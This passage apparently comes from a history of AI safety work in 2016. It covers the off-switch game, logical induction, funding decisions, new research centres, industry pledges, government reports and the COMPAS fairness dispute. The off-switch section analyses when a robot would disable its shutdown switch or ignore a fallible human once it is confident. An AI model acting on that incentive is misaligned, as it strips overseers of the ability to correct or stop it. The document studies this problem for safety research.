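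Making one of each leads to a total reward of 1 + 50 = 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ) and making two paperclips leads to 92θ. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. In simulations, a robot also learned to navigate a grid under 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations planned to be instructive led to better results than expert ones on every measure. They worked best when the robot expected the human to act fairly well but not perfectly.

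For designers, this means that experienced users will probably not behave as a learning algorithm assumes. But the best pair of strategies requires both players to agree before the game starts on how they will interpret each other, a requirement Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". The human in their model also knows her own preferences, represented by θ, exactly, which few people do.

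### The off-switch game

The same group then applied this idea to Bostrom's worry that a machine would avoid shutdown, since a robot cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Earlier work by MIRI had tried to cancel this incentive, but at best it made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) aimed to give the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

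In the game, the robot can carry out an action worth *U* to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either permits the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but does not know *U*.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to *U* = +10 and 0.3 to *U* = −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off has a value of 0. A rational human would permit the action only if it was good, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more than acting at once.

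Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever way *U* turns out. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

Deferring is better than acting only if *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the human can be quite unreliable and still be worth asking. But if the robot is certain that *U* = 10, acting is worth 10 and deferring only 10(1 − *e*), so any chance of error makes deferring worse. If it is certain that *U* = −20, it does better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of *U* should defer only to a perfectly rational human.

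A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the paper, the human permits the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 10, she would allow the good action 73% of the time and the disastrous one 12% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 4.4. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

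Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

π′ measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is attractive when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices are informative. It is a bad idea when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, because the car knows what to do and the toddler does not.

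Engineers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that greatly overestimates its own uncertainty cannot tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. A robot's uncertainty also shrinks as it observes more of a person's behaviour, which weakens its reason to defer. That is fine if it has learned correctly, but a robot that is confidently wrong will ignore a fallible human when she needs the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

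Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a first stage in which the human sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risottos she prefers, and the robot estimates her utility from them. They proved that when the human is fallible, a robot will defer only if it is uncertain, but that uncertainty alone is not enough. In the example above, the robot is uncertain throughout and still stops deferring once *e* passes 6/13. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did.

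Benavoli and colleagues also added a penalty for communication. If asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain will not defer even to a perfectly rational human, since her answer cannot improve the outcome. They also criticised an earlier reformulation of the game for modelling an irrational human as somebody who tries to minimise her own utility, which few people do.

Both versions of the game treat acting without asking as equivalent to disabling the switch. But ordinary software often acts without asking, and people can still turn it off. The theorems therefore explain when a machine should consult somebody more convincingly than they predict when it will resist being turned off. They also assume a robot whose goal is to serve the human, which nobody in 2016 knew how to build.

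### Logical induction

The off-switch robot can reduce its uncertainty about a person by observing her. Researchers at MIRI were interested in logical uncertainty, which can be resolved without observation. It is uncertainty about a statement that logic already settles but that nobody has had time to work out. In 2016, for example, mathematicians had plenty of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis but no proof. A machine may likewise have to guess what a program will output before it has time to run it.

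Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, as any true statement does, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a standard for reasoners who have not done the calculation yet.

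They described beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents 75% confidence that the statement is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems and publishes them. Every day, traders look at past and present prices and decide what to buy and sell. Only traders who can work out their strategy for day *n* in polynomial time count, meaning that the number of steps they need grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

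The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues measured these gains and losses by valuing the trader's holdings in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. The criterion is a weaker version of the requirement in an old argument for ordinary probability, which holds that a rational person's beliefs should not let anybody construct a set of bets she is sure to lose.

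The main theorem is that for any process that proves theorems, some computer program produces prices that meet this criterion. The program lists all the polynomial-time traders, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one "trading firm", adding more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no money. For such prices to exist, the traders' orders have to change smoothly as prices change. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, the market would have no stable price. A trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price.

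Many other results are proved by describing a trader who would profit if they were false. For example, if the price of some statement never converged, then for some *p* and ε it would fall below *p* − ε and rise above *p* + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, making at least 2ε per round. The trader never holds more than one share, so its risk is limited, but its profits would grow without bound. This would violate the criterion, so every price must converge. By similar arguments, the price of every provable statement approaches $1, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability.

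For example, the market can price claims about the digits of π before they are proved. Suppose each day's question is whether another digit is a 7, and the digits are all too far along to calculate in the time available. If no efficient method predicts the answers, the price on each new question will approach 10 cents. If the market kept charging 20 cents, a trader could sell a share every day and profit in the long run, because only about a tenth of the shares would pay out. Once the program has had time to calculate a particular digit, the price of that share moves to 0 or $1.

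Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes enormous amounts of computation and has no way to choose which questions are worth working on. Nearly all of its guarantees concern the distant future, and no program can calculate in general how long the price of a provable statement will take to get close to $1. Such a program could be used to test whether any given statement is provable, and logicians have shown that no such test exists. The paper is valuable because it defines good reasoning under limited time, which people had been trying to do since at least 1950.

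### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Logical induction was part of MIRI's main research agenda, Agent Foundations. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford that May, Yudkowsky (2016) explained why the institute thought such basic work was necessary. He asked whether anyone who could specify an arbitrarily powerful agent's preferences could get it to safely move a single strawberry onto a plate. He mainly argued that the difficulty lies in directing such an agent at all, even towards a trivial task, rather than in choosing noble goals for it. He compared the problem to rocketry, where parts that work on the ground break under extreme stress. The same month, MIRI announced a second agenda, on systems descended from existing machine learning. Jessica Taylor and colleagues set it out in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", and some of its topics, such as limiting side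 effects, overlapped with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund MIRI and found the institute's work unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty, and recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Its technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, who all co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also took part. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

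Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers generally found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper on formal proof. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but instead gave it $500,000 for one year, partly as a reward for drawing attention early to the problem of value alignment.

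The outside reviewers were no more impressed than the four advisers, who could be suspected of bias because they had just published a competing list of problems. Christiano was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. The more serious weakness of the evaluation was that no outside reviewer assessed logical induction, the result MIRI valued most. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after an in-person presentation.

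MIRI (2016) replied that most of the criticisms were reasonable or needed a longer conversation. It had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made progress. But it pointed out that two of the papers they had dismissed led directly to logical induction, which it took as evidence that those papers were steps in the right direction.

MIRI's position gained some support in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also become less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had made several others in the field. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the work would prove extremely valuable. One enthusiastic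 review is weak evidence for such a large increase, though the first decision had also rested on a few opinions.

The advisers' doubt about relevance has held up better than the low opinion of MIRI's technical ability. Today's leading AI systems are all built with deep learning, and their developers do not use logical induction to make them safe. MIRI has largely moved away from this kind of mathematics. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI during the review, called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

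## The funders, university centres, companies and governments that took up AI risk

The grant to MIRI was a small part of Open Philanthropy's commitment to AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, decided in 2016 to spend more senior staff time on AI risk than on any of its other causes.

### Open Philanthropy's bet

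Open Philanthropy judged causes by how much was at stake (importance), how little others were doing (neglectedness) and whether extra effort would help (tractability). Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, based the case for AI's importance on transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave three ways AI could be transformative. It could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then transforms the world. It could do the work that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to bring about a comparable change itself.

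Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave little weight to expert surveys because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three of his technical advisers, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. They were close friends of his, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample of researchers.

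In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his main argument for the decision, Karnofsky distinguished misuse by terrorists or authoritarian governments from accidents. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was unlikely, partly because people would take precautions, but that the stakes outweighed the low probability. He gave less priority to job losses, which he expected to develop gradually. As evidence that the risks were neglected, he noted that the few organisations working on them had little contact with mainstream machine learning, and that Musk, the only private funder of similar size, was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

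Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think any technical work would be obsolete by the time transformative AI arrived, because the methods would have changed completely. That argument is much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and he had also come to believe there were already useful technical problems to work on.

Karnofsky's team tested these views in 25 confidential conversations with AI researchers and met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk, so scepticism was probably more common in the field than the conversations suggested. Karnofsky also listed doubts of his own. His advisers and the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, might be an echo chamber. Companies might do all the necessary work anyway.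 Publicity about the risks might provoke regulation, which he thought would probably be unhelpful at that stage.

Half of the 20 years have now passed, and 10% looks low. The experts polled in November 2025 put the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, well before the 20 years end, at more than 20%.

### The centres at Berkeley and Cambridge

Karnofsky saw few grants ready to make, so Open Philanthropy also paid to create new institutions. Its largest AI grant of 2016, $5,555,550 over five years, helped Stuart Russell launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley that August. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that the centre would concentrate on value alignment. Its investigators included Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who had worked with Russell on the off-switch game, and professors at Cornell and Michigan.

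Open Philanthropy wanted to build a field as much as it wanted particular results. A centre at a leading university would let students discover the subject and consider a career in it, and would help make safety research an ordinary part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's study of earlier philanthropy suggested that successful attempts to build fields very often included new academic centres. The funder also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on these risks than Russell.

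The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so it would need other donors. Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast so that it could check its judgement later: a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with a grant of $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The renewal suggests that Open Philanthropy was pleased with the centre, but it does not establish whether the forecast came true.

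The Leverhulme Trust paid £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The centre opened in 2016 with partners including Berkeley and Imperial College London. Its philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists studied a wider range of subjects than Russell's group, from the transparency of algorithms to AI's effects on democracy.

### The Partnership on AI

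On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind founded the Partnership on AI. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) described it as a nonprofit forum for discussing AI's benefits and challenges and agreeing on best practices. The founders pledged it an undisclosed sum over several years. According to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), they did not set it up to lobby, though Eric Horvitz of Microsoft hoped its research would help regulators see where rules might be appropriate.

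The Partnership on AI set out its members' promises in eight principles, called the *Tenets*. Members say they will work to protect privacy, make AI robust and understandable, and oppose uses that would violate human rights. But they promise only to "endeavor to uphold" these principles, and the tenets include no inspections or penalties.

Apple joined in January 2017, and by 2019 the Partnership had more than 100 members, including charities and universities. One of them, the digital-rights group Access Now, resigned in October 2020. It had hoped to influence companies' behaviour, but had not found that the Partnership changed their attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, a position it conceded the Partnership could never take.

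de Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, offers broader evidence. He studied 24 AI companies that had joined the Partnership or published principles of their own. Half had produced neither training materials nor software to put the principles into practice. Google, Microsoft and IBM had done far more, including releasing free tools for detecting bias and explaining a model's decisions, and de Laat thought it unfair to accuse them of mere "ethics washing". He could not tell whether their own products had improved, however, because companies published their procedures but not the results.

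The Partnership on AI's most useful product for accident research is probably the AI Incident Database, which it launched in 2020 and which now holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. In the Partnership's tenth year, *Progress Through Partnership* announced an annual report on whether the actions organisations describe produce real results. This check would have been far more valuable in 2016, when the companies were making their first promises.

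### OpenAI and the case against openness

OpenAI was not among the Partnership's founders. It had launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments. It received much less than that, and said in 2024 that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million.

In its first year OpenAI released two free tools for reinforcement learning. Gym, released in April 2016, gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing their algorithms. Universe, released in December, let agents use games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse, and the boat-racing agent came out of that work. Musk wanted as many people as possible to have AI because he thought this was the best defence against misuse, since no small group would then have its power alone.

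In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) agreed that openness would probably do good in the near term. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't deprive anyone else of it, so publishing it spreads the benefits at little cost. Publishing also helped companies recruit, since talented researchers wanted to build reputations and preferred employers that let them publish.

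He was worried about the period just before somebody builds superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. Suppose the leader needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system. It can wait if it is two years ahead, but if it is only one month ahead, waiting would let a less careful rival overtake it. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system a hundred times slower. Openness also increases the number of rivals, and it takes only one reckless rival to go ahead without safeguards. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 41% with five rivals (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% with twenty.

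Bostrom accepted Musk's point that openness makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI, but he doubted that a world with many AIs would be safer. Systems built from the same published code might all contain the same flaw, and having several AIs does not mean that any will protect people. He noted that competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. He favoured openness about safety methods and about an organisation's goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to supervise its plans. His conclusion also depended on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want advanced AI soon, even at some extra risk.

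OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted part of this argument. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and in 2023 it withheld nearly all technical details of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Secrecy has not given any company the comfortable lead that Bostrom thought would leave room for caution. Several developers remain within months of one another, partly because researchers take their ideas with them when they change employers, a way for ideas to spread that Bostrom mentioned in his paper.

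### The White House and other official reports

In May 2016, the White House science office announced a series of public workshops on AI. One of the five, in June, was about safety and control. The office also invited written comments and received 161.

These comments, which MIRI sampled in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), show how quickly "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had spread. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, said its five problems were the right technical challenges for companies to keep in mind. Bostrom's institute listed scalable oversight and reward hacking among four topics ready for funding. Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, said that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but he still urged the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". The US Chamber of Commerce said that fears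 of rogue AI misunderstood the technology.

The government published its conclusions on 12 October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, counted 23 recommendations. The main ones, according to FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI*, were to prioritise basic and long-term research, write a government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, release more open training data, and consider an agency, modelled on the Pentagon's DARPA, for risky AI research projects. For products such as cars and drones, the council wanted officials to start from existing safety rules and ask whether AI required changes to them.

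The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He wanted people to watch for signs of general intelligence, but expected them to have decades of warning.

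The council's argument made sense for research funding, since work on reward hacking or oversight is useful whether or not the danger is real. It is less convincing for policies that take years to prepare, such as plans for slowing development, which are worth making only if the danger might be real. The council also called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, while citing a survey in which half the respondents thought it at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years after that period ended. Karnofsky's 10% estimate is consistent with "very unlikely". He and the council differed mainly over whether that chance was high enough to act on, and a foundation that can accept frequent failures has more reason to act on it than a government does.

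Stanford's "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", published six weeks earlier, gave even less attention to the long term. Its panel of 17 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, examined eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care and policing. The panel found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Like the White House, it opposed regulating "AI" as a single thing and asked for more technical expertise in government. But it emphasized research into fairness, privacy and social effects, and did not ask for work on controlling highly capable systems.

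In a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, published in May, Mady Delvaux called for EU rules on liability for damage by robots, a register of advanced robots and a European agency to advise on them. She also asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons". In October the UK House of Commons science and technology committee thought it was too soon for general regulation and asked the government to set up a standing commission on AI. In December the engineers' association IEEE published a first draft of "Ethically Aligned Design", asking engineers to build human values into autonomous systems and to consider safety from the start of a project.

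The promises companies made in 2016 were voluntary, but laws now impose some duties on AI developers. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Companies still favour regulating themselves as well. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a plan for a body modelled on the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers.

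### "Machine Bias" and the two measures of fairness

The most influential dispute of 2016 about AI's present harms was over COMPAS, a much simpler program than AlphaGo. Sold by Northpointe, it scored defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime, and American judges used the scores to help decide bail and sentences. In May the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", by Julia Angwin and colleagues. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new criminal charges within two years.

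ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Its data give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

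The first two rows were ProPublica's evidence of bias. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a score suggesting that they would. Northpointe replied in July with figures like those in the third row. A medium or high score meant nearly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, so Northpointe believed the test treated both groups equally.

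Both sides had their figures right, and the conflict comes from the fourth row. For example, consider two groups of 100 people, with 60 reoffenders in group A and 30 in group B. A test that flags two-thirds of the reoffenders in each group flags 40 in A and 20 in B. If the test is also fair in Northpointe's sense, two-thirds of the people it flags in each group reoffend, so it must wrongly flag 20 people in A and 10 in B. Only 40 people in A do not reoffend, compared with 70 in B, so the test wrongly flags 50% of the people who do not reoffend in A and 14% of those in B.

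The general relationship, which Alexandra Chouldechova published that October, is

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the test flags. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it misses, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the test never wrongly flags anyone. In September Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. Their conditions can all hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

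A court could bring the false positive rates closer together by requiring a higher score before it treated a Black defendant as dangerous. It would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

ProPublica counted new charges, which are an imperfect measure of new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its own cut-off date should have excluded. This raised the overall rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%, but hardly changed the two error rates the article relied on.

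This debate soon separated from research on accidents. The National Science and Technology Council had called fairness and safety technically related, since people working on either try to prevent unintended behaviour. But COMPAS had not malfunctioned, and Northpointe defended its results, so they were not an accident in the sense used in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". People disagreed about which errors a court should accept and who should decide, and engineers cannot settle that by specifying an objective more carefully.

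Researchers working on AI accidents and those working on AI fairness also competed for attention. Four days after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in *The New York Times* that anxiety about superintelligence distracted from the discrimination AI already caused. The two groups then built separate institutions. A $27 million fund for AI ethics, whose donors included the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, opened in January 2017, and fairness researchers held their first annual conference in 2018. Accident research depended mainly on Open Philanthropy and the AI companies.

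The split has lasted. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on bias, lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute that de Laat traces to a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Gebru and three of her co-authors objected that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the people AI was already harming.
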